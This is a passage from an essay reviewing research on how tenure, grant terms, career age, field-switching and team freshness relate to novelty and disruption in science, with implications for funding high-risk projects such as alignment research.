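It is also unclear how much of this small increase is due to tenure. Publication rates change abruptly at the tenure year, but novelty rises gradually, with no obvious break according to Tripodi and colleagues. Tenure could cause a gradual rise, since projects started after the decision may take years to be published. But so could experience, if people become more adventurous or better read over time. The researchers used the comparison by career age for publication rates but not for novelty, so experience remains a possible explanation. A general drift towards unusual references isn't the explanation,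 because they reached the same conclusion when they ranked papers for novelty only against others from the same subfield and year. They describe the link between tenure and novelty as a correlation.

The measure may also miss how likely a project is to fail. A professor can cite an unusual mixture of journals in a safe project, and a mathematician could spend ten years on a famous unsolved problem while citing only the usual journals in her subfield. The data show a small change in how professors combine existing knowledge, but they don't show that professors take on projects with a 5% chance of success.

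### Where the hits went

Tripodi and colleagues found that professors' work became more novel after tenure, but both the number of hits and their share of papers generally fell. They defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year. These professors also tended to publish their most cited paper before tenure, although among scientists in general it can fall anywhere in a career. The researchers suggest that more novelty and fewer hits together fit the idea that professors take more risks after tenure, since risky work should fail more often.

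Some of their own results suggest another explanation. They compared three sets of papers by about 5,000 professors who had started a new topic after tenure. Papers from before tenure on topics the professor later kept had the highest hit rate. Papers from after tenure on the same topics did much worse, and papers on new topics came in between. If risk-taking were the main reason for the decline, the new topics should have done worst, because they were also the more novel ones. Instead, the hit rate fell most on the topics professors continued. Tripodi and colleagues point out that a line of research may yield less over time. Luck probably plays a part too, because people tend to keep the topics on which they have had a hit, and the next paper on such a topic will usually be less successful.

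The comparison overstates the average return on trying a new topic because it includes only professors whose new topic led to papers. It leaves out anyone who spent three years on a new idea and published nothing. Still, the result gives little support to the worry that established researchers waste their job security when they leave their old subject, since the papers that fell furthest were on the old subject.

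Most professors respond to tenure by adding a topic or two to their existing work, and there is little sign that many choose a high-risk project because of their new security. The insurance argument about who should attempt high-risk projects is therefore weaker than its logic suggests.

### Grants that tolerate failure

Tenure protects a researcher's salary but doesn't pay for her research. In biomedical science, the terms of the grant may matter as much as the terms of the job. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two kinds of grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, leaves the scientists it selects largely free to choose their projects, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, gave grants with short review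 cycles and results specified in advance, and failure made renewal difficult.

The study covered 73 scientists whom the institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 and followed their work through 2006, according to a blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009) about an early version. The appointees were already well regarded, so Azoulay and his co-authors compared them with NIH scientists, giving the most weight to those whose earlier records made them look like likely appointees. They measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any constant difference between the groups would cancel out.

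The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the similar scientists with NIH grants. They also changed the direction of their research in ways that suggest they were exploring new topics. Supporters of job security hope it will have both effects, but neither study of tenure found both.

This result may overstate the grant's effect, because the weighting can account only for what the economists could see, such as earlier papers and citations. The institute's selectors may have known more. If they chose a scientist because she had just shown them an exciting unpublished result, her hits would have risen with or without the grant. An appointment also brings prestige, which may attract citations and strong students. A writer on the science blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that Azoulay himself is unsure how well the model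 would work on a larger scale. A funder that picks 73 people in three years can choose among the best scientists in the country, but one that supported thousands would have to include many who are less able to use the freedom well.

Even so, this study conflicts less with the studies of tenure than it first appears to, because they make different comparisons. Azoulay and his colleagues compare scientists with similar people over the same years. The studies of tenure compare professors with their own earlier selves, in years when they were working towards a deadline and doing well enough to earn promotion. Almost any later period would look worse. A decline in hits after tenure therefore doesn't prove that security reduces hits. An assistant professor who spent ten more years on probation might have declined too.

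The two arrangements also differ in their long-term incentives. Tenure permanently removes the penalty for failure, and any reward for a breakthrough has to come from elsewhere, such as prizes, promotion or colleagues' respect. The Howard Hughes scientists were safe from an early failure but still had a reason to produce results eventually. Azoulay said, "What you want to provide incentives for is future performance, not performance today." Manso's best contract for exploration works this way, and the findings fit it. Tenured professors explore a little more and produce fewer hits, while the scientists with patient but demanding funding explored more and produced more hits. Since the people, the money and the comparisons also differ, we can't tell from this evidence how much of the gap comes from the later reward.

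If it is the main cause, a funder who wants high-risk projects should prefer a long grant with a serious review at the end to a permanent post, and could offer such a grant to a researcher of any age. However, the economists, the professors in fifteen disciplines and the Howard Hughes scientists had all proved themselves before they received their security, so the studies provide little evidence about what a researcher fresh from a doctorate would do with five protected years.

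## At what point in their careers do scientists do their most original work?

The age at which scientists seem most original depends on how researchers measure originality. If early-career researchers were better at original work than their seniors, they would have a strong claim to high-risk projects whatever their job security. Many people think they are, and popular accounts of science are full of examples like Albert Einstein, who published the special theory of relativity at 26 and spent much of his later career arguing against quantum mechanics. A few famous cases can't show how common this pattern is, so researchers have studied Nobel Prizes, highly cited papers and the publication records of millions of scientists.

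### The age of Nobel-winning work

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), the economists Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg calculated how old 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine were when they did their prizewinning work. At the start of the twentieth century, roughly two-thirds of laureates had done that work by the age of 40, and about a fifth by 30. By the end of the century, almost nobody in any of the three fields had done it by 30. In physics, only about a fifth had done it by 40, and the average age at which laureates did it had reached 48.

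The rise was uneven. In the 1920s almost a third of the physicists did their prize-winning work by 30, because quantum mechanics was then replacing much of what older physicists knew. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he wrote the first paper of the new theory. After that, the age at which physicists did their prize-winning work rose for the rest of the century.

Jones and Weinberg link these changes to the length of scientists' training and the amount of theoretical work in a field. Laureates finished their doctorates later as the century went on. Those who won for theory were also about four years younger, on average, than those who won for empirical work. Experimenters often have to master equipment, raise money and build a team before they can start, while theorists only need to understand the problem. But the change within physics over the century was much larger than four years, so the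 type of work probably matters less than how much a person has to learn before doing original work. Alignment research has a short literature, so people might be able to do original work early, although they still need to learn mathematics or machine learning first.

### Discoveries per scientist and per paper

A list of discoverers' ages means little without the number of scientists at each age. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that about 18% of the scientists leading projects funded by the National Institutes of Health were 36 or younger in 1980, compared with about 3% in 2010. If scientists in that age group had made 6% of the major discoveries in both years, that would be a third of their share of project leaders in 1980 but twice their share in 2010.

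In papers published in 2003 and 2004, the philosopher K. Brad Wray challenged the belief that young scientists make most of the important discoveries. According to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008), he found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of the significant ones. This seems plausible, because middle-aged scientists have usually finished training and acquired a laboratory but still have many years to use both.

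Jones had already examined whether an ageing workforce explained the rise in the age of discovery. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel laureates and great inventors were about six years older at the time of their achievements at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. An older workforce would produce such a rise even if productivity at each age stayed the same. He modelled the two effects separately and found considerable support for a change in productivity by age. Innovators began producing major ideas about eight years later than before, and didn't make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age.

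The number of papers scientists publish at each age also affects when their most-cited work appears. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's papers, the timing of top papers across the group hardly changed.

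This is compatible with a visible peak in mid-career. Suppose a physicist publishes 10 papers in her first decade, 20 in her second and 10 in her third. Each paper has the same 1 in 40 chance of being her best, so there is a 50% chance that her best paper comes from the second decade, when she wrote half of them. A biographer might mistake this peak in output for a peak in creativity at 40.

Sinatra and her colleagues explain a paper's citations as the product of luck and a personal factor that stays roughly constant through a career. If they are right, a funder who wants a highly cited paper should focus on the individual researcher and give little weight to career stage. Their result is weaker evidence about originality, because a paper can collect many citations by doing something familiar very well. It also excludes anyone who left science within 20 years of starting.

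Averages also depend on whether they include people who have left research. Gingras and his co-authors studied 6,388 professors and researchers in Quebec who published at least one paper between 2000 and 2007. Among those still publishing at a given age, the average number of papers in the top 10% by citations kept rising until 70. Among everyone of that age, it rose until about 40 and then levelled off. A university can use the average over everyone to predict what its professors will produce. A funder who receives applications only from people still doing research needs something closer to the first average, although it makes older researchers look better by leaving out those who stopped publishing.

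A third measure, the average number of citations per paper, fell among Quebec researchers until they were 50 to 55 and then rose again. Gingras and colleagues think it fell because mid-career researchers publish a lot, so their ordinary papers lower the average even while the number of excellent ones goes up.

A weakness of these studies is that they compare 60-year-olds with 35-year-olds in the same few years instead of following the same people over time. Abramo, D'Angelo and Murgia (2016), in *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance*, made the same kind of comparison among 11,989 Italian full professors and found that performance fell steadily with age in every discipline. Italian professors' pay doesn't depend on their research, so differences in pay can't explain the fall. But the older professors got their posts in a less selective period and may have been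 less productive from the start. Kwiek and Roszka describe a study by Kyvik and Olsen that compared surveys of 5,367 Norwegian professors from 1982, 1992 and 2001, and suggested that differences between generations may account for the apparent decline with age.

If older scientists do become less original, their existing knowledge, habits and job duties are likelier causes than mental decline. Abramo and his co-authors cite evidence that the abilities researchers need, such as attention and verbal fluency, don't fall significantly until about 80, when most have retired.

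### More novelty, less disruption

Citation counts can't separate an original paper from a popular one. In *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (*Science*, May 2026), Cui, Lin and colleagues tried to do this by measuring novelty and disruption separately. They studied 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020.

They found that novelty, the linking of separate ideas, rises with career age, while disruption, the displacing of older work, falls. In a subset of 64,385 people with careers of 40 years or more, the chance of producing a paper among the 10% most disruptive started at about 25% and fell sharply with career age in all seven broad fields. Lingfei Wu, a co-author, told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, that aging people are no less creative, but are creative in a different way.

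Measures of novelty and disruption can easily move in opposite directions. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), two of whom also worked on the *Science* article, examined 41 million papers in *Innovation by Displacement* and found that the more novel ones tended to be less disruptive. They use Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as an example. Any young logician would have cited its seven references, so it would score as conventional on a novelty measure. Turing, who was 24, used them to replace the usual picture of logic with one based on machines and procedures. Someone with thirty years of reading can draw on more fields than he could, but combining two established ideas seldom makes either obsolete.

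Cui and colleagues also found a "nostalgia effect", in which the average age of the papers a scientist cites increases by about one month for each year of their career, or about two and a half years over 30 years. The paper that scientists cite most often over their careers typically appeared about two years before their own first publication.

The effect also seems to spread to other people. By comparing preprints with the published versions, Cui and colleagues found signs that older reviewers push authors towards older references, and they found similar pressure within research groups. To check the citation counts, they collected 235.6 million sentences in which scientists cite one another, and people labelled 20,000 of these by whether they criticised the cited work. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago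 article, that the text supported the patterns in the citations.

The ageing of references agrees with earlier evidence from Quebec, where professors cited increasingly recent literature until about age 40 and increasingly old literature after that. The rise in novelty fits the small increase that Tripodi and colleagues found after tenure. The fall in disruption is harder to interpret, because papers in general have become less disruptive over time. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 105 studies of this trend, most of which report a decline. In one of them, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. A scientist who worked throughout that period would seem to become less original even if age had no effect. Comparing each paper only with others from the same year removes this problem.

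The selection problem described earlier for tenure also affects the 40-year careers. Scientists whose first papers did well are more likely to have stayed in science, so their later papers look worse by comparison.

### Are Iraq and Nigeria the most disruptive countries?

Cui and colleagues argue that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, produce more disruptive science than countries with older workforces, such as the United States. In June 2026, Larrègue and Gingras used the same data to identify countries left unnamed in the published chart. Iraq ranked first, with positive disruption scores for 57.5% of its papers, and Nigeria had 56%. India ranked 26th with 34.3%, and China ranked 66th with 26.9%.

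Career age can't explain these differences, because authors in Iraq, Nigeria and China had almost the same average career age (5.2, 5.5 and 5.4 years). It seems unlikely that Iraq and Nigeria make breakthroughs at twice China's rate. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index reflects referencing habits that have little to do with discovery, or that authors in these countries cite local work instead of the international literature. The ten most disruptive countries averaged 2,608 authors each, compared with 40,348 in the ten least disruptive.

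Gaps in the databases could also produce this result. Suppose ten later papers cite an Iraqi paper, eight of them also cite at least one of its references, and thirty other papers cite only the references. Using the formula from the first section, its disruption score is (2 − 8) / (2 + 8 + 30) = −0.15. Now suppose the database doesn't cover most of those references because they are in local journals, and only five other papers, and none of the ten, cite the few it does cover. The score becomes (10 − 0) / (10 + 0 + 5) = 0.67, which makes a paper that developed existing work look highly disruptive.

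The odd ranking of countries doesn't by itself refute the finding about careers. Poor coverage of Iraqi journals may still affect a chemist's early and late papers equally. But the databases are also less likely to include older literature, which could make the papers a scientist wrote in the 1970s look more disruptive than those she wrote in the 2000s. Ranking papers within a single year helps here too.

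### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American universities could require professors to retire at 70. Cui and colleagues used the end of mandatory retirement as a natural experiment to test whether older professors keep a field attached to old work. If they do, letting them stay should make American papers cite older literature. Many other things affect what scientists cite, so the researchers looked at how the gap in reference age between the United States and the United Kingdom changed after 1994. They concluded that ending mandatory retirement caused a lasting shift towards older references in the United States.

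Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. References in scientific papers had been getting older for most of the century. When Larrègue and Gingras extended the comparison beyond the ten years in the article, they saw no break in 1994. In OpenAlex, the database Cui and colleagues used, the gap between the countries began to open around 1989, five years too early for a change in 1994 to have caused it. In Web of Science, a more selective database, there was almost no gap. From 1995 to 2024, the average cited paper was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones.

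They also stress that the two countries' figures have a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because two lines that both rise for decades will be highly correlated even if a small gap opens between them. The gap that opened before the rule ended is more damaging, since it means the countries were already diverging for some other reason.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by older authors' own citations alone. If references get one month older with each year of an author's career, a shift of 0.3 years (3.6 months) would require the average American author to have had 3.6 more years of experience by the late 1990s. If 2% of authors were professors over 70 who would otherwise have retired, with careers 30 years longer than average, they would raise the average career length by only 0.6 years and the average age of references by 0.6 months. The other five-sixths of the effect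 would have to come from their influence on younger colleagues.

Even a clear effect on references would leave the main question open, because citing slightly older papers isn't the same as having fewer new ideas. France, Germany and Switzerland still make university professors retire, but Larrègue and Gingras note that none of them scores higher on disruption than the United States.

### New foundations or useful tools?

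Cui and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply. But one of them, James Evans, had already begun to re-examine the disruption index with another co-author. Fang and Evans (2025) first posted *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* in October 2025, and a later version tests the *Science* article's findings about age.

They sort each citation of a paper by what else the citing paper cites:

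- A citation is foundational if the citing paper also cites more of the later work that builds on the paper than of the earlier work the paper built on.
- It is extensional if the citing paper cites more of the earlier work.
- It is generalizing if the citing paper cites neither.

A paper's foundation, extension and generalization indices are the shares of its citations that fall into each group. People usually cite a paper without citing earlier work when they are using it as a tool. For example, a biologist who uses ImageJ, a popular program for analysing scientific images, can cite an article about it without mentioning any earlier software. The article therefore gets a high disruption score even though it didn't overturn earlier work. About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive are generalizing.

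Like the Bose–Einstein condensate paper, R-CNN is important work with a low disruption score. It showed in 2014 that deep neural networks could find objects in pictures far better than earlier methods, and it changed its field. But 41% of the papers that cite it also cite AlexNet, the network it adapted, so it scores as a continuation. Fang and Evans ranked Nobel-winning papers against others from the same journal and year, using citations from the first five years. The average winner was at the 52nd percentile on disruption and at about the 85th on the foundation index.

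They then compared 131 countries, using 12.9 million papers. Countries whose authors had longer careers scored lower on disruption, but most of the difference came from generalization. Over a five-year period, raw foundation index scores had a weak positive association with career age, and there was no significant association once they ranked papers against others from the same field and year. On these figures, countries with more experienced scientists produce fewer portable tools and reviews, but just as much work that founds new lines of research.

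The results changed when they gave papers at least ten years to collect citations and used versions of the indices that, like the disruption index, also count citations to the older work. All of these versions, including the foundation index, then fell with career age, and the disruption measures fell most. This result deserves some weight because highly novel work often takes a decade or more to be recognized. But these are comparisons between countries, which differ in much more than the ages of their scientists.

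Scientists' tendency to build on their own work may also explain part of the fall. Fang and Evans found that self-citations, about 11% of the total, treat a paper as an extension of earlier work more often than other citations do. A researcher might introduce a method in her first paper. If ten later papers cite it without its references, and ten more cite only the references, its score is (10 − 0) / 20 = 0.5. Her second paper, just as original, applies the method to a new problem. Ten papers cite that one too, but six of them also cite the first paper, and again ten cite only the references. The score is (4 − 6) / 20 = −0.1. A beginner has no earlier papers for anyone to cite alongside the new one, so some of the decline may come simply from having earlier papers.

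As their careers go on, scientists cite older work and combine it in more unusual ways. They also write fewer papers that others cite without also citing the work they build on, especially papers that others use as tools. The answer to whether they are also less likely to found a new line of research depends on how long one waits for citations and how one adjusts the index. These findings are milder than Evans's statement to Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". They are also averages, and Lin and colleagues found that scientists who keep moving between fields remain innovative throughout their careers.

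### From papers to projects

Even a reliable decline in disruption would be hard to use when deciding who should attempt a high-risk project, because the disruption index doesn't measure risk. An engineer who publishes a convenient software library for training sparse autoencoders might get a very high disruption score for a project that was almost certain to work.

It is also unclear whose originality an early paper reflects. A doctoral student often writes her first paper on a problem her supervisor chose, using the supervisor's equipment and money. If the paper turns out to be disruptive, it counts as early-career work, but that doesn't mean she would have done as well if she had chosen the problem and run the project alone.

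The greatest difficulty is still that we have no record of failed attempts. Suppose that a field has 1,000 early-career and 1,000 senior researchers. In the early-career group, 200 people try a high-risk project and 10 succeed. In the senior group, only 20 try one and 2 succeed. Early-career researchers then make five times as many breakthroughs, but their success rate per attempt is 5%, against 10% for senior researchers. A funder with one more project to give out should prefer a senior researcher if those rates would hold for the next person who tries. But the 20 senior researchers who tried may have been unusually well suited to high-risk work, in which case their advantage would shrink as the funder persuaded more of their colleagues to try it.

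## Do new ideas come from the young or from people new to the field?

Most early-career scientists are both young and new to their subject, so if they displace older ideas more often than senior scientists do, either could be the reason. If youth is the cause, a funder who wants bold projects should look for people in their twenties, but if newness is the cause, a 50-year-old from another science might do as well.

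In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". By "paradigm" he meant the theories, methods and model solutions that the members of a field share. He argued that both groups have had little practice with the old rules, so they are quicker to see that the rules no longer work and to think of others.

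In a footnote, Kuhn called the claim about youth a cliché that badly needed systematic investigation. Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953) had useful data on the ages of discoverers but didn't separate work that changed a field's basic concepts from other contributions. Work that changes basic concepts is also a small part of science. Larrègue and Gingras quote earlier research finding that most breakthroughs answer a question the field is already working on and draw on its current literature, so experts may well have the advantage in making them.

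### Why youth and newness are hard to separate

On Kuhn's explanation, new ideas come from people new to a field, and youth matters only because young scientists haven't had time to become committed to anything. Other explanations depend on age or rank. Wray, in *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent*, lists some advantages that people claim for young scientists, including greater creativity and more time for research, since older colleagues are busy with administration and judging other people's work. A 50-year-old who changes field might recover some of that time, because she wouldn't yet have committee work in the new field.

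Scientists seldom move into a new field late in their careers, so the data include few people who are new without being young. In Poland, according to Kwiek and Roszka, scientists typically publish their first indexed paper at about 30 and often stay at the same university for decades. Very few people enter academic work later, so almost every newcomer in such a system is young.

Suppose that a field has 1,000 researchers, that 3% of newcomers make a breakthrough and 1% of everyone else does, and that age has no effect at all:

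| Group | Researchers | Expected breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Young newcomers | 270 | 8.1 |
| Young, already established in the field | 100 | 1.0 |
| Older newcomers | 30 | 0.9 |
| Older, already established in the field | 600 | 6.0 |

About 2.5% of the young researchers make a breakthrough, compared with 1.1% of the older ones. Someone who knew only their ages would conclude that being young more than doubles the chance of a breakthrough. Only the 30 older newcomers could show that this is wrong, and many studies include too few of them for a useful comparison.

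John Dalton was in his late thirties and had spent years studying the weather when he worked out the atomic theory that reorganised chemistry. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that after a field's leading scientist dies, people who weren't previously active in it write much of the highly cited new work. But researchers need data on many people who changed fields at different ages to find out how common cases like Dalton's are.

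### Scientists who keep changing fields

In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin and colleagues used 49 million publications by 3 million scientists, from 1900 to 2020, to measure how readily each scientist enters new fields. Counting a person's fields isn't enough, because anyone who publishes for longer will probably have a longer list. They looked instead at how fast the list grows. If F is the number of different fields a scientist has published in after N papers, then roughly

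F ~ N^β

where β is a number that differs from one scientist to another. With a β of 1, every paper would be in a new field. With a β of 0, the scientist would never leave the first one. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his publications increased his list of fields by about 65%. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23, and each doubling increased his by about 17%. Lin and colleagues call the quarter of scientists with the highest β generalists and the quarter with the lowest specialists.

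They then followed 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, and calculated the chance that a paper of theirs was among the 5% most disruptive. That chance fell with career age in every group, including generalists. But generalists had a higher chance than specialists at every stage, and late-career generalists did about as well as specialists starting out.

This is the best evidence that being new to a field explains part of what people credit to youth, since the late-career generalists were no longer young. The decline among generalists could be due to age, but it could also be because they enter new fields less often as their careers go on, as the formula implies. A scientist with Simon's β whose first paper was in one field would have published in about five fields after ten papers, but would add only about two more between the 90th paper and the 100th.

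Scientists who change fields seem to do best when they learn the central ideas of the new field and replace one of them. Importing ideas from their old field seems to help less, although many people assume that these scientists do well because they combine ideas from several fields. Lin and colleagues found that papers citing work from more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive, and that all-generalist teams did better than other teams however broad their references were. Generalists were also more likely to have first read the paper they cite most often later in their careers, while specialists tended to keep citing work from their early years. Li and colleagues found that the most disruptive papers often draw on their own field's core journals.

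These findings are all correlations, and they have several other possible explanations. Lin and colleagues calculate β from a scientist's whole career, so the causation could run backwards if an early disruptive paper gives someone the reputation and money to explore. Generalists write a larger share of their papers alone, and small teams tend to have higher disruption scores. The self-citation problem from the previous section also favours generalists, whose latest paper may have no predecessors for later authors to cite with it. Generalists may also have different referencing habits, the objection Larrègue and Gingras raise to comparisons by career age.

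Generalists also publish fewer papers a year throughout their careers. Suppose a specialist writes four papers a year, each with a 4% chance of being highly disruptive, and a generalist writes two and a half, each with a 6% chance. The specialist can expect 0.16 highly disruptive papers a year and the generalist 0.15, which is almost the same. A funder paying for years of work would care more about these yearly rates than about the chance per paper.

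Early-career researchers are not necessarily free to move. Lin and colleagues compared 87,840 scientists with their doctoral supervisors and found that people tend to resemble their supervisors in β, so specialists tend to train specialists. The share of generalists among new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines studied.

### What a move costs

In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Benjamin Jones and their co-authors found a penalty for changing direction. They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. A paper scores 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if none of them overlap. If a neuroscientist used to divide her references equally between two journals, and her new paper divides them equally between one of those and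 a machine-learning journal, the paper scores 0.5.

The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their papers had. The pattern held in millions of papers and patents, in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown stronger over the past five decades. The penalty also appeared when outside events drove the change, as when scientists from many fields turned to Covid-19, which suggests it is not just a result of people changing direction when their work is going badly.

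*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) is evidence that changing fields can hurt people's careers even when they have little expertise, reputation or network to lose. People who applied for a doctorate outside their earlier discipline were less likely to get in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely than others to become exceptional in publications or citations. The last result matters most here, because a high-risk project is worth attempting only if a few people succeed spectacularly.

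Applicants to a new discipline faced a penalty about three-quarters smaller when one of their recommendation letters came from someone who published in that discipline, although the evidence is only suggestive. An applicant who has worked with someone in the new discipline may be better prepared as well as better connected.

Outsiders of any age can have trouble getting others to consider their work. According to *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle*, the conditions that help outsiders make new contributions also make it harder to carry those contributions through. Its example is John Harrison, an English clockmaker without formal credentials. He built a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude, a problem most experts expected astronomers to solve. Parliament didn't settle his reward until 1773, when he was 80.

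Staying with the same line of work can reduce a researcher's impact too. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers the years in which deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over AI research. Scientists who kept closest to their own earlier work had less impact than those who changed, partly because their topics went out of fashion. Someone who continued to work on kernel methods, an older family of techniques, would have lost citations however good the papers were. But comparing papers only with others on the same topic in the same year reduced the gap by only about a fifth. A researcher in a field that changes this quickly has to weigh the risks of changing direction against those of staying.

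### Do the two findings conflict?

Hill and colleagues found that moving makes a paper less successful, while Lin and colleagues found that people who keep moving do more disruptive work. Both findings can be true because the two teams measure success differently.

Suppose a scientist writes a paper in her usual field and 100 later papers cite it. Of these, 40 cite none of its references and 60 cite at least one. Another 100 papers cite its references but not the paper itself, so its disruption score is (40 − 60) / 200 = −0.1. She then moves to a new field and writes a paper that only 10 others cite. Of these, 7 cite none of its references and 3 cite at least one. Another 30 cite its references but not the paper, so it scores (7 − 3) / 40 = 0.1. The second paper has a tenth of the citations but a higher disruption score.

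The two studies also compare different things. Hill and colleagues' score depends on how far a paper is from its author's earlier work, so it reflects the difficulty of the move. Lin and colleagues look at whole careers, in which someone may do badly for a few years after each move and still do better overall. But their sample includes only people who were still publishing after 40 years. If a failed move drove some scientists out of research, the generalists who remained would make moving look better than it is.

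Hill and his co-authors found that papers far from their authors' earlier work make less use of established combinations of knowledge. In Uzzi and colleagues' data, papers with unusual combinations needed a conventional core to do well. A newcomer who hasn't yet learned what a field takes for granted will struggle to provide that core, which may explain part of the penalty.

A high-risk project needs to both displace older work and find readers, since a paper with ten readers won't change a field. Newcomers seem more likely to write something that could replace existing work, but less likely to get anyone to use it.

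### Teams with new members

Teams may gain some of the advantage of newness by bringing in new people, without anyone changing field. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, tested this on 482,566 papers published in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1893 and 2010. They defined a team's freshness as the share of its authors who had never published with any of the others. For example, a team of four has a freshness of one half if two members have published together and the other two have never published with anyone on the team.

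Papers by fresher teams were more disruptive and influenced a wider range of work. Zeng and colleagues compared teams of the same size, because larger teams tend to be less disruptive and are also less likely to be fresh. All the authors were new to one another in 54% of two-author teams but only 4.6% of eight-author teams. The pattern held among teams of the same size, among teams whose members had published similar numbers of papers, and in different periods, and results were consistent in computer science and chemistry. Fresh teams received fewer citations over ten years, but this difference disappeared among authors with similar numbers of earlier papers.

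Zeng and colleagues found that new working relationships added almost nothing once they accounted for how many members were new to the whole team. For example, if two pairs of past collaborators form a team of four, most of the relationships are new, but the freshness is zero because everyone has already worked with someone on the team. An alignment group that wants fresh ideas might therefore gain more from hiring someone its members haven't worked with than from merging with an unfamiliar group.

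The study found that papers were more disruptive when team members hadn't worked together before. They were also more disruptive when the team's average career age was lower, even when the researchers compared only completely fresh teams or only completely familiar ones. But the people with short careers in these data were also new to physics, so the study still doesn't show which of Kuhn's alternatives mattered, youth or newness to the field. It doesn't establish cause either, because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, a physicist might have a new idea first and then look for new people to help with it.

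*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) covers 29 million articles and defines beginners as authors with no earlier publications. Teams with a larger share of beginners were more disruptive at every team size, in all eight decades and in all 19 disciplines. The relationship is weak, with a correlation of 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the differences in disruptiveness between papers. Beginners did best alongside early-career colleagues or co-authors whose previous papers had been disruptive. Teams with many beginners received fewer citations on average, but the most disruptive papers from teams made up mostly of beginners tended to be highly cited.

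Kamal and Baten also found that these teams cite less popular papers, which may raise their scores for reasons unrelated to originality. Few other papers cite obscure references, so R in the disruption formula is small, which makes a positive score higher even if later papers cite the article itself in the same way.

### The price for an experienced scientist entering alignment

The tenured physicist from the first section may combine a newcomer's freedom with a senior researcher's security. If newness is what matters, she is a better candidate for a high-risk project than a doctoral student, who has the same freedom without the security.

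But she would lose something by moving, mostly time. Suppose she produces nothing for two years while she learns machine learning, and half her usual output for the next two. With 20 working years left, she gives up three years' worth of work. The move is worthwhile if each of the 16 years after that is worth at least 19% more in alignment than in physics. If she had only five working years left, the one year after the transition would have to be worth four times as much as a year in physics. A 25-year-old with 40 years ahead of him would need a gain of only about 8%, but a failed move could leave him without a doctorate.

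More experienced scientists seem to be moving further from their earlier work. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average distance advanced authors moved rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while the average for junior authors stayed about the same. Language models may have made it easier for experts to read and write outside their own subject, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. These figures also don't show whether the longer moves led to good work.

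A shorter move should carry a smaller penalty, but it may also bring less of a newcomer's freedom. The physicist could apply the mathematics she already knows to neural networks. She would be productive sooner but would probably bring her old assumptions with her. If she started again with the central problems of alignment, she would be closer to the kind of newcomer Kuhn had in mind but would probably face the full penalty.

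She also differs from the late-career generalists in Lin and colleagues' study, who had been entering new fields for decades and may have been unusually good at it. Someone who spends 24 years in physics and then moves once would have a low β and count as a specialist. The study's results are therefore more encouraging for a senior scientist who has already changed subject two or three times and done good work afterwards. A funder recruiting from other sciences can check for that in a list of publications.

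## What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies?

A newcomer with a good idea still has to compete with the people who already lead the field. Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. The economist Paul Samuelson later shortened this to the line that science progresses one funeral at a time, which people often credit to Planck.

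Planck's principle holds that older scientists resist new theories and that fields change when their leaders die. Either claim could be true without the other. Older scientists might be open-minded but still deter newcomers because they are hard to compete with, or they might be stubborn but have no influence on anyone else. If older scientists reject new ideas, a funder has a reason to give a high-risk project to someone younger. If they only crowd others out, the funder has a reason to help outsiders of any age enter the field.

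### Do older scientists resist new theories?

Researchers have mostly used famous theories to test whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept new ideas, because they can look up when each scientist was persuaded. One test followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. Age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution, according to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a 2019 paper by the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, reports little support for the claim in any of the three tests it cites, which are Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), Gorham (1991), and Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995).

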